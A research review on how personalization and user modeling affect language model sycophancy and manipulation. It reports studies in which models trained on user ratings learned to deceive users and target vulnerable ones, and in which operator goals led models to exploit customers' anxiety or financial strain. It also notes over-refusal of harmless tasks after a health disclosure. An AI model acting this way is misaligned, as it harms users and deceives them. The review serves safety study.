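*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) distinguishes a model's warmth from its independence of judgment, or whether it keeps its own view when the user disagrees. Kelley and Riedl tested nine models on five datasets, adding a short description of an invented user to some prompts. Another model then compared the personalized and ordinary replies in pairs. A result of 50% means personalization made no difference.

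Personalized replies were usually warmer than non-personalized ones. They were more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons on personal advice and 64% on moral conflicts, and they used softer, less directive language in about 70% of comparisons on both topics.

The results for independence depended on the model's role. When it gave personal advice, the personalized reply accepted the user's view of the problem more readily than the unpersonalized one in only 27% of comparisons. Knowing something about the person apparently helped the model question their assumptions. On moral conflicts in which the user was at fault, personalization changed neither how readily the model accepted the user's view nor how much blame it assigned. In debates, the model first took a position, and the user then agreed or disagreed with it. The personalized reply was more open to the user's opinion in 73% of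 comparisons when the user disagreed and 68% when the user agreed. A similarly long description of Washington, DC, had no such effect, so the extra text alone does not explain the result.

The debate result is limited evidence of lost independence, because the judging model looked for words such as "might" and "perhaps", which a model can use while keeping its position. Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates with one model, Qwen3 235B, and counted how often it switched sides. Giving it a description of its opponent did not make it switch significantly more often. It switched more often when the opponent argued from personal experience, but this also changed the arguments themselves. On law and philosophy questions with a known answer, personalization did not consistently make models more likely to accept a user's wrong answer.

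Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made three models much less willing to criticize users, whereas Kelley and Riedl found no change in blame for the same kind of conflict. One likely reason is that Jain and colleagues told the models to personalize their answers, while Kelley and Riedl supplied the description without saying how to use it. The instruction may have had more effect than the information, as on the first day of the DeepMind trial. The studies also used different models and measured blame differently, so a direct comparison would need to vary the instruction and the information separately.

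### Irrelevant details and missing options

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, present PRISK, a test of three side effects of personalization. They gave 13 models a profile of the user, conversations retrieved from memory, both or neither. The profile covered ten attributes, including age, job, health and emotional state. These are the average scores, where 100 is the best possible:

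| Measure | Neither | Conversations only | Profile only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personalization | 100.0 | 95.4 | 50.9 | 54.0 |
| Including useful options | 81.3 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 39.6 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 86.9 | 67.3 | 30.9 | 25.3 |

Wang and colleagues summarize these results as average degradations of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. Apart from rounding, each figure is the difference in points between the first and last columns, not the share of answers that went wrong. The three scales also measure different things.

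For irrelevant personalization, a judging model rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the rating to a scale from 0 to 100. The loss of 45.9 points is a little under two steps on the original scale. In one example, a retired police officer asked what GDP measures, and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared it to crime statistics. In another, a student asked what a balance sheet shows and received a correct explanation, followed by advice about her anxiety and lack of sleep. Scores varied widely between models. With both kinds of information, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6.

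To measure how many of the useful options a user gets to see, the researchers combined the answers that models gave to 50 invented users into one list for each question, then had a model mark the options that would help a particular user. Answers included about 81% of the useful options when the model had no personal information, and about 40% when it had both kinds of personal information. Which options were missing depended partly on the user's gender, age and physical health. A user is unlikely to notice this, because each answer can look sensible to someone who doesn't know what it left out.

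The sycophancy rating is harder to interpret. The judging model rated how far the personalized answer had moved toward the user's preferences, compared with a general answer. Personalization is meant to produce some of that movement, so a low score does not always mean a bad answer.

Telling the models to first consider whether the personal information was necessary nearly eliminated irrelevant personalization in some of them. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 15.6 to 91. But its share of useful options rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%, so a user's profile can still narrow a model's answer even when the model stops mentioning it.

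Personal information can also make a model less willing to help. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on harmful tasks and harmless counterparts. Some prompts didn't describe the user, some began with a few lines about the user's job and hobbies, and some added to those lines the sentence "I have a mental health condition." Claude Opus 4.5 refused 28% of the harmless tasks when given no description, 38% when given the job and hobbies, and 46% when the health disclosure was added. DeepSeek 3.2 refused 48%, 57% and 62% of the harmful tasks in the same three conditions.

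The effect of the disclosure itself was modest, and often not significant after correction for multiple tests. The models may have treated the disclosure as a reason for extra caution or reproduced a stigma from their training data. In either case, one remark stored in an assistant's memory could lead it to refuse the user's ordinary requests.

### Why approval makes a user model valuable

Developers commonly train assistants to produce replies that people rate highly. Kelley and Riedl point out that personal information helps a model predict which reply a particular person will like. This can encourage sycophancy even if nobody intends it.

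As an invented example, suppose everyone rates a balanced explanation of a tax policy 7.5 out of 10, while a slanted explanation gets a 9 from people it leans toward and a 3 from people it leans against. A model with no information about the reader picks the right slant half of the time, so its slanted explanations average 6, less than the balanced one. If the model predicts the reader's politics correctly with probability q, slanted explanations average 9q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 6q, which is more than 7.5 when q exceeds 0.75. A more accurate user model can therefore make slanted explanations score higher than balanced ones, even though the model's goal hasn't changed.

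This would explain why the political explanations moved toward students' views only when the model understood those views. But most people like to be told they did nothing wrong, and a model can predict that without any information about the user. This may be why all five models were often sycophantic even without context.

Two other results show that models respond to what they can infer about a user's wishes. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. In Kelley and Riedl's debates, models were more open toward invented users whose descriptions suggested they wanted validation. But neither study compared models trained with and without approval ratings, so the evidence that such training causes this is indirect. Training on users' own feedback can even teach a model to target susceptible people, as the next section describes.

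### Comfort, fit and understanding

A defender of personalization could reply that these studies count ordinary helpfulness as a defect. A gentler tone may help someone in distress take in bad news, and a shorter list of options can be easier to choose from. Wang and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that matching a user's emotional state may be welcome in a conversation about mental health but out of place in an answer to a factual question. Large changes in a model's behavior did not bring equally large changes in how useful people rated its answers.

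The strongest evidence in favor of personalization is Kelley and Riedl's finding that personalized advice challenged users' assumptions more often. *Tailored to you* also describes an experiment in which people preferred replies from models trained on their individual preferences to unpersonalized replies. But preference is weak evidence of benefit, since people may also prefer flattery. In the DeepMind trial, participants did not find the personalized chatbots more useful than the control version.

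None of these studies tested comprehension, although improving it is one of the best reasons to adapt an explanation. Researchers could give people either a personalized or a standard explanation of a mortgage, then ask them to calculate what a missed payment would cost. The DeepMind trial asked people whether they would act on the chatbot's advice, but not whether they did or whether their relationships improved.

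The sycophancy studies mostly measured the models' answers, not what happened to people who relied on them. Kelley and Riedl cite separate experiments in which sycophantic answers made people more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict. None of these studies tested whether personalization strengthens that effect.

The DeepMind chatbots had instructions not to speculate about participants, so the trial also did not measure the effects of the inferences that commercial assistants draw about users. The longest of the studies collected two weeks of conversation, much less than an assistant with memory can collect from a regular user.

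## Do models use people's weak points against them?

A model may exploit people's vulnerabilities because its training rewarded doing so, even if the developer never intended that. It may also do so because an operator gave it a commercial goal and a customer mentioned something the model could use to meet that goal. Researchers have produced both kinds of behavior in experiments.

### Training on users' approval

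Developers usually pay people to rate a model's replies, but they can also collect ratings from users for free, for instance through a thumbs-up button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model might learn from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that had already been through safety training, and repeated these steps until its ratings stopped improving:

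1. The model replied to simulated users, whose situations Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written.
2. A language model playing the user rated each conversation. This was usually another copy of Llama, but GPT-4o-mini in one setting.
3. The researchers selected the conversations with the best and worst ratings.
4. Training made replies like those in the best conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst less likely.

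In the first experiments, every simulated user gave high ratings to harmful replies that pleased them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to give such replies in all four settings. It encouraged users to act on urges such as drug use. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error message. It played down the risks when users asked whether to skip their medication, and it endorsed users' political views, however extreme.

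Many people who ask for help with an addiction would disapprove of a chatbot that encouraged it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of "gameable" users, their word for people whose approval a model can win by harmful means. The other users rewarded sound advice. Before each conversation, the model received a memory profile with the user's history and character traits. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and give everyone else appropriate advice.

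In one example, Mateo has shouted at his sous chef and snapped at his wife. The trained model received the same message from him with two different profiles. When the profile described him as independent, the model praised him for facing his anger and offered to help him find its causes. When the profile described him as gullible, the model blamed his staff and his wife and told him to assert his dominance over them.

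Exploiting a small minority of users raises a model's average rating only if the model can identify them very accurately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of users are gameable, and that they rate a harmful reply one point higher than good advice, while everyone else rates it one point lower. Giving the harmful reply to everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96. If the model instead gives it to a share h of the gameable users and, by mistake, to a share f of the others, the change is 0.02h − 0.98f. With h at 0.9, this is positive only if f is below about 1.8%.

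The profiles made targeting easy because they listed traits such as a tendency to follow suggestions without questioning them. In further experiments, the model learned to target people from subtle differences in their first messages, or from what they wrote next. But half of the users in those experiments were gameable, so the calculation gives a positive result whenever f is smaller than h. The experiments do not show that subtle clues would be enough to pick out 2% of users.

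### Attempted remedies and later findings

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behavior by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. This had little effect on the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

They also had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead. For example, when the tool failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass, the model suggested that reading so many subtitles might be tiring. A filter that looks for obvious harm will miss this, because the remark would be reasonable if the assistant weren't hiding a failed booking.

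Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original, probably because the tests did not include the kind of user that triggered the behavior. Adding the safety examples improved some scores without making the model much safer. The model's private reasoning was also an unreliable warning. When given space to think before replying, the model sometimes reasoned about manipulating the user, but mostly it justified whatever training had rewarded.

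Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) later found, in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, that an assistant became more dishonest after training on simulated interactions in which only 10% of users were biased. Paid raters are harder to target individually because the model usually has no information about them, but their ratings can still reinforce bias. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that raters compare replies the model itself wrote, and that their choices show which reply they prefer but not why. If the biased replies are also the best written, raters who choose them for their quality will reward the bias as well.

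### A goal the customer never sees

One sentence in an operator's standing instructions may be enough to change a model's behavior without retraining. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline customer who says that money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund. With no sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When the researchers instructed it to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's shortage of money as a reason to take the voucher.

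The researchers tested 15 models on 540 scenarios about everyday decisions in areas such as health, housing and travel. They asked each model 20 times for its own recommendation and kept a scenario only if the model clearly preferred one option. The operator then instructed the model to promote the other option. When the model promoted that option more often, the instruction was the likely cause, since the model had advised against it before.

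Each customer message contained one sentence about the customer's situation. The sentence either disclosed a vulnerability or stated the opposite, and the rest of the message stayed the same. The operator's instructions came in five versions:

- no goal
- a plain goal
- a goal the assistant had to hide
- a goal described as approved company policy
- a goal with points for success and advice to consider what the customer believes, wants and fears

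The researchers dropped scenarios in which a model had no clear preference, leaving 7,745 combinations of model and scenario. They tested each combination with four types of disclosure, two versions of the message and five sets of instructions, and collected two replies per condition, for a total of 619,600 replies (7,745 × 4 × 2 × 5 × 2).

Two language models labeled every reply. A reply "pushed" if it steered the customer toward the operator's goal. It "exploited" if it used the customer's situation as a reason to choose the option the operator favored, decide at once or stop asking other people. Expressing sympathy did not count as exploitation. The two models agreed well on pushing (0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on exploitation (0.60). Two people also labeled 300 replies. Where they agreed with each other, the models' shared label matched theirs 96% of the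 time.

### Measuring whether a model targets vulnerable people

Jiang and colleagues needed to separate targeting from general pushiness. An assistant with a sales goal may press everyone to take the voucher and mention whatever each customer has said. They therefore used a difference-in-differences, which compares how much the goal changes the replies to two groups:

τ = (e_goal,vulnerable − e_none,vulnerable) − (e_goal,control − e_none,control)

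Here, e is the share of replies that exploit what the customer disclosed. In an invented example, adding the goal raises e from 2% to 25% for airline customers who say money is tight. It raises e from 1% to 12% for customers who say money is not an issue, because the assistant sometimes argues that they can afford to give up the refund. The increases are 23 and 11 percentage points, so τ, the difference between them, is 12 points. If e rose by the same amount for both groups, τ would be zero, however large the increase.

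The table shows τ in percentage points when the models had a plain goal.

| What the customer disclosed | What the matched control said | Nine open models | Six closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe anxiety | Feeling calm | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| Very little money | No money worries | 10.4 | 9.0 |
| Little understanding of the subject | Good understanding | −3.4 | −6.8 |
| Nobody to talk to | Family and friends to talk to | 0.0 | −0.6 |

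The effects of anxiety and financial strain are statistically significant for both groups of models. The negative figures for low knowledge probably do not mean beginners are safe. An assistant can also flatter customers who say they understand the subject, by telling them they know enough to go ahead, and the labels for exploitation include this.

Anxiety and money worries also had different effects. In the open models, anxiety raised exploitation by 14.5 points when the operator wanted to sell something more expensive or faster, but by only 1.7 points when it wanted the customer to skip a protective step. Money worries raised exploitation by 5.7 points in the first case and 12.7 in the second. This makes sense, since an anxious person may want quick relief and someone short of money may want to avoid an expense. One Gemini model, whose goal was to get a customer to stop a ten-day course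 of antibiotics on day four, called the remaining pills an expensive precaution and told him to save his money.

### Differences between models

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal, and 12 used customers' distress or financial strain to do so. In the open models, the share of replies that pushed the goal option rose from 13.9% with no goal to 54.1% with a plain goal and 69.3% with a goal that offered points for success. The version with points also raised the targeting of distress to 11.6 percentage points and of financial strain to 15.8. That version both offered a reward and asked the model to think about the customer's mind, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered.

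The three Gemini models followed a plain goal in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies. The newest, Gemini 3.6 Flash, targeted vulnerable customers more than the average, by 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 points for money problems.

OpenAI's newer models, by contrast, pushed a plain goal less often. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 66.9% of replies, GPT-5.4-mini in 31.3%, and GPT-6.1-sol in 2.1%, close to its rate of 1.4% with no goal at all. GPT-5.4-mini used statements about financial strain less often than matched statements about having no money worries. When the researchers told it to sell seat selection for $120, it advised a customer short of money not to pay. Evidently, a capable model does not have to exploit people when an operator gives it a sales goal. The test included no Claude models.

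When told to hide the goal, the open models pushed less, in 26.2% of replies. They no longer targeted distress but still targeted financial strain, by 10.2 points. In one reply to a customer worried about money, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave what looked like a balanced price comparison, then ended by offering monthly payments for a $3,000 package of laser treatments, the option the operator wanted to sell.

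Another experiment, by Addison Wu, Ryan Liu and colleagues, suggests that the problem extends beyond these 15 models. They tested 23 models whose instructions gave them a conflict of interest over advertising. According to Intelligibberish's *Your AI Chatbot Would Rather Sell You Something Than Help You* (2026), most put the company's profits before the user's welfare, and they treated richer users better.

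### Detecting exploitation from the conversation

A regulator or a customer's browser has access to the conversation but not the operator's instructions. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained small language models to tell exploitative pushes from ordinary sales talk, using equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time. The better of their two detectors was right 79% of the time when given only the assistant's reply, and 83% when also given the customer's message. General-purpose models without this training averaged at most 62%.

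The detectors were trained only on replies from open models with a plain goal, but they also worked on replies from GPT and Gemini models and on replies with a hidden goal. They did worse in several other situations.

The detectors had trouble with vulnerabilities that were missing from their training. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, leaving one vulnerability out of training lowered their score from 0.84 to 0.73. They also missed exploitation more often when it targeted the people who most needed protection. In replies from the closed models, one detector missed 30.4% of the cases involving customers short of money, but only 3.3% of those involving customers with no money worries. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a comforting sentence and an exploitative one may share most of their words.

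False alarms would be common in practice. In a set of replies where 9.1% were exploitative pushes, the best detector found about two-thirds of them, but about a third of the replies it flagged were not exploitative. Exploitation is probably rarer in most real conversations, so a larger share of flagged replies would be false alarms.

Showing that an operator is responsible is even harder. A model may push an option on its own, so Jiang and colleagues also trained detectors to recognize pushes that came from an operator's goal. When the assistant had to hide the goal, these detectors scored only 0.61 on open models and 0.53 on closed ones. Two people who tried the task on 50 such replies got 56% and 66% right. Adding hidden goals to the training data raised the score on closed models to 0.84, but an operator could still hide a goal in a way the training data did not cover.

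### What hidden goals do to people's choices

Jiang and colleagues measured what assistants wrote, not whether customers followed the advice. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people follow an AI's advice, using 233 participants. Each participant read about someone facing a decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Participants rated one good option and three harmful ones, discussed them with an adviser based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

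The neutral adviser tried to help. The other two had a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options, and one of them also had a list of psychological tactics. In the financial decisions, about 60% of ratings shifted toward a harmful option with either hidden-goal adviser. For the neutral adviser, the preprint's results section and abstract give different figures, 28% and 36%. In the emotional decisions, the figures were about 42% with a hidden goal and 13% without one. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that, in the published version, the odds of preferring a worse option increased roughly five to eight times.

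Most participants did not object to the advice. In the financial decisions, 87% found the adviser with a hidden goal but no list of tactics helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. When the adviser also had the list of tactics, 29% of participants mentioned an ulterior motive, compared with 13% without the list.

The list of tactics did not lead more people to choose harmful options. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough and that sophisticated tactics are unnecessary. But both advisers with hidden goals were also told to reason about the person's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses, so the experiment did not test a hidden goal alone. All three advisers also had the participant's scores on a short personality test. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the effect came from knowing about the person.

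It also gives only weak evidence about who is most vulnerable. In the financial decisions, people with lower self-esteem made significantly more harmful choices. Unemployed people and people who trusted AI more seemed to do so too, but those results were not statistically significant.

A larger experiment found a similar effect on a choice with a clear right answer. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes how 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When the researchers told a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference.

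Expertise may offer little protection. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyze data with an AI agent. For each of several decisions, the agent favored one of two defensible options, chosen at random. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The study shows that people can adopt an assistant's preferences and later explain them as their own, though this was not manipulation, because the agent argued honestly and both options were reasonable.

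Other advice has no measurable effect on what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking with an AI adviser, talking with a human adviser or receiving no advice. Participants found the AI more trustworthy and convincing than the human, but donations did not differ across the three conditions. People may follow an adviser more readily when choosing between unfamiliar products than when deciding how much of their own money to donate.

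### Predicting how far a person will move

An assistant that could predict how a conversation would change someone's beliefs could use that prediction to choose its replies. Shen and colleagues tested such predictions on their 1,035 conversations with GPT-4o, some of which had a hidden incentive. Before and after each conversation, participants had rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement, such as that AI can provide emotional support.

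The researchers first applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Only one of the nine resulting scores, an overall rating of persuasiveness, correlated with how far people's beliefs moved to a statistically significant degree, and the correlation was just 0.14. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it succeeded.

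Four language models then read each conversation and the person's first rating, and predicted the second. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. The best model, GPT-4o, was wrong by 14.3 points on average. Since people's ratings moved by only about 16 points on average, always predicting "no change" would have been almost as accurate. Two of the other models did no better than that.

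Adding the person's demographics and personality scores clearly improved the predictions of only one of the four models. This fits the persuasion trials, where such facts added little. A long chat history could still help more.

### How realistic the experiments are

The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments rewarded harmful advice because the researchers had instructed them to. The results therefore show what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users could plausibly behave this way, since some people like to hear their wishes endorsed and many rate an answer before its consequences appear. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people toward serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on forms of user feedback. That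 is consistent with their findings, but it does not show that the training caused those cases.

The memory profiles are partly realistic, since some entries in the study of donated ChatGPT records described earlier mentioned loneliness or a fear of failure. But a note that someone is lonely is a much weaker clue than a statement that they follow advice without questioning it. A real developer would also combine users' ratings with many other training signals.

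Jiang and colleagues' scripted customers state their weaknesses outright, so the experiment tests whether a model will exploit a vulnerability but provides little evidence about whether it can find one. The woman with the banking app in the first section never said that she was anxious or short of money, so an assistant would have to infer both before it could exploit them. The customers also receive only one reply. In a longer conversation, they could object or ask a friend, but the assistant would have more chances to learn what persuades them.

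The operator's goals were also unusual, because each went against the model's own recommendation. Many businesses sell products that suit their customers, so the push rates are not estimates of how often real customers receive bad advice. The results also do not show whether GPT-6.1-sol would promote a product it considered suitable.

The experiments with real people left out those who may be most at risk. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition, and their participants made decisions for an imaginary person. Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes topics. These precautions were sensible, since deliberately manipulating people in distress could harm them. Researchers could reduce the risk by using donated chat histories. They could have models write the next reply with and without an operator's goal, then check whether the goal makes the replies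 exploit what the person disclosed. Nobody in distress would be shown those replies.

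## How is manipulation tested now, and how could the depth of user modeling be measured?

Developers already test whether their models can manipulate people. In the most detailed of the published tests, the model talks to strangers, so the results are little evidence of what it could do with a good model of the user. Testing the depth of user modeling requires other comparisons, and several experiments already include parts of such a test.

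### The largest test of manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, which covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Each study had the same basic steps:

1. Participants gave their starting position on a scale from 0 to 100. In finance, for example, they divided an imaginary sum of money between a steady fund and a risky one.
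2. About a third of them read cards that favored one option. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one option.
3. Participants gave their position again.
4. They decided whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser or risking a small cash bonus.

The researchers steered Gemini in two ways. Under explicit steering, they told it to use specific manipulative tactics to reach its hidden goal. Under non-explicit steering, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive people or make things up. The table shows how many participants switched to the option that Gemini or the cards promoted, counting only those who at first preferred the other one.

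| Subject | Cards | Gemini, non-explicit steering | Gemini, explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Gemini's advantage over the cards was largest in finance, where it also led more people to risk their bonus (60–62%, compared with 52%). It did worst in health, where people chose between two invented food supplements. Among people who already leaned toward the promoted supplement or were undecided, Gemini under non-explicit steering strengthened the preference in 50% of cases, compared with 58% for the cards.

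Participants found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health than about the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on health may have made it keep closely to the information in its instructions. Gemini's result was also weak partly because the health cards used as the baseline were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements.

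Results from India differed significantly from British or American results in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to act, for example by giving up part of their bonus, although their existing views strengthened less often. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that findings from one country may not hold in another. But these comparisons don't show that Gemini itself was more effective in one country than in another, because they pool people who talked to Gemini with people who read cards, and the policies discussed varied by country.

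### Manipulative tactics and their effects

An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and blaming or disparaging an outside group. So a hidden goal was enough to produce some manipulation, even when the instructions did not ask for it.

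Both percentages depend on what the judge counts as manipulation. On clear examples, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. On a harder set with many borderline cases, it agreed with lay raters only 57.3% of the time. Experts who labeled a small sample of the harder cases agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and did not agree with the lay raters at all.

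Explicit steering more than tripled the share of manipulative replies, but in the policy studies it had no significantly greater effect on what people believed or did. In the studies on other topics, its effect was significantly greater on only a few measures, such as how many people switched supplements. People changed their beliefs less in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those where Gemini disparaged outsiders or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations don't establish which tactics work, because Gemini may have appealed to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

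Gemini's instructions in these studies did not include a profile of the participant. The researchers asked people about their financial knowledge, attitude to risk and concern for their health, but only after the conversation. They left the study of highly personalized manipulation of vulnerable people to future work.

A model could therefore become much better at inferring what people are like from long histories without raising its score on this test. A low score is also weak evidence about the same model in a product with months of memory. King says Google DeepMind has released the materials for running the test, so other researchers could adapt it. They could ask the personal questions first and give Gemini the answers in half of the conversations.

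### What developers report about their models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller version of the test, with 610 participants in the UK. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without instructions to manipulate. Both models influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but neither came near the company's early-warning level. The difference in influence between the two models was not significant, though a study of this size could miss a modest difference.

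Google DeepMind bases its verdict mainly on efficacy, because its capability threshold concerns how far someone could misuse a model to change beliefs and behavior. A model that tries to manipulate people more often, but succeeds no more often, therefore comes no closer to the threshold. Outside testers hired by the company also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful replies. That test measures what the model will write for a malicious user, not how it treats the person it is talking to.

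Some developers now routinely include manipulation in their safety assessments. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to it, including a section on independent external testing. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists it as a misuse risk alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven risk areas it assesses.

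Earlier company tests measured how persuasive a model was, but not how much more persuasive it became when it had information about its audience. In 2024, Anthropic compared how far people's opinions moved after they read arguments by Claude models and by human writers. When OpenAI released its o1 model that year, it compared the model's arguments with human replies from a Reddit debating forum. OpenAI also tested whether o1 could get another AI model to hand over money or say a secret word.

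### Four possible measures of depth

Researchers could measure the depth of user modeling, or its effects, in at least four ways.

| Measure | What testers compare |
|---|---|
| Accuracy beyond base rates | The model's guesses about a trait, and guesses based only on how common the trait is |
| Gain from a longer history | Predictions of a person's choices from a long history, and predictions from a short one |
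| Extra persuasion | How persuasive the model is with a profile of the person, and without it |
| Extra exploitation | How much a sales goal changes the replies to people who disclose a weakness, and to people who state the opposite |

### Accuracy beyond base rates, in bits

One bit is the amount of uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If a share p of people have some trait, the uncertainty about whether a random person has it is:

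H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Suppose 20% of an assistant's users are in financial strain. The uncertainty about whether any one user is in strain is H(0.2), or 0.72 bits. A model reads the users' messages and sorts the users into two equal groups. In one group, 2% are in strain, and in the other, 38% are. The remaining uncertainty is 0.14 bits in the first group and 0.96 bits in the second, an average of 0.55. The model has removed 0.72 − 0.55 = 0.17 bits, or about a quarter of the uncertainty.

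The percentage of correct answers would not reveal this. Most people in each half are not in financial strain, so the best yes-or-no guess is "no" for everyone, which is right 80% of the time with or without the model. But a lender who contacted only the second half would reach people in financial strain almost twice as often as one who contacted users at random.

In a real test, the model would give a probability for each person. Testers would divide the probability it gave to the true answer by that answer's base rate, take the base-2 logarithm and average the results across people. A model that gave probabilities of 2% and 38% to the two halves would score 0.17 bits. If it gave the second half 80% instead, its score would fall to −0.13 bits, which is worse than using the base rate alone. But anyone who had the true answers for some users could correct the overconfidence and recover the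 useful information, so testers should make the same correction before deciding how much a model can reveal.

A score in bits can make a dangerous ability look trivial when the trait is rare. If 1% of users are in a mental health crisis, the total uncertainty is only 0.08 bits per person. A model that identified them all perfectly would score less than half as much as the model that roughly sorted users by financial strain. Testers should also report how many of the affected people the model finds and how many others it wrongly flags.

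Adding up the bits for different traits would count some information twice when the traits overlap, as income and financial strain do. It would also give a bit about whether someone likes short answers the same weight as a bit about whether they are in debt. Separate scores for each trait would be more useful than a single total.

### Predicting choices from a longer history

A model can have many facts about someone and still fail to predict what they will do, as the digital twins showed. A second test could measure how well a model predicts a user's next choice from one conversation, a month of conversations, and a year of them. The history would have to end before the choice, and testers would remove any message in which the user announced it.

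Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the option the user picks after reading one of the user's conversations, and 0.6 after reading a year of them. The gain is log₂(0.6/0.5), or about 0.26 bits. Testers would average this over many choices and users. They would also need to give the model another user's history of the same length as a control, because extra text can change a model's answers even when it has nothing to do with the user.

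People's consistency sets a rough ceiling on prediction accuracy, as in the interview study described earlier. If a model's predictions stop improving well below that ceiling, the model may be unable to use a long history, or the history may not contain the right information. If they reach the ceiling after three conversations, the model has already learned most of what it needs, and remembering more adds little.

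The results would also depend on which choices testers include, because the interviews helped Claude with survey answers but not with the money games. A test meant to give warning of manipulation should include decisions that require people to spend money or effort, such as whether they accept a loan offer.

### Persuasion with and without a profile

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) already implements a version of the third measure. It contains almost 700 debate topics, counseling problems and everyday requests. For each one, the AI model DeepSeek-v3.2 plays a client with a detailed profile that includes education, occupation and style of speaking. The model under test has three turns to change the client's opinion, outlook or plans. DeepSeek-v3.2 then rates the effect on a nine-point scale.

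Giving ten models the client's profile, with an instruction to plan their approach, raised the effect by 18.24% on average. Han and colleagues also tried other profiles with two of the models. One was the profile in their collection least like the client's, and two others came from models that inferred the client's traits from the conversation. The table gives the average effect across all three kinds of conversation.

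| Profile given to the persuader | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-v3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 4.47 |
| The least similar profile | 3.74 | 4.56 |
| Inferred by DeepSeek-v3.2 | 4.21 | 4.85 |
| Inferred by a small model trained for the task | 4.26 | 5.05 |
| The client's true profile | 4.80 | 5.30 |

The wrong profile made little difference on average, so most of the gain came from accurate information about the client. In debates, however, the wrong profile gave DeepSeek-v3.2 about a third of the gain that the true profile did. Subtracting the wrong-profile score from the true-profile score is therefore a better measure than subtracting the score with no profile. The true profile raised the two models' effect by 22–32% in debates but by only 4–5% in counseling.

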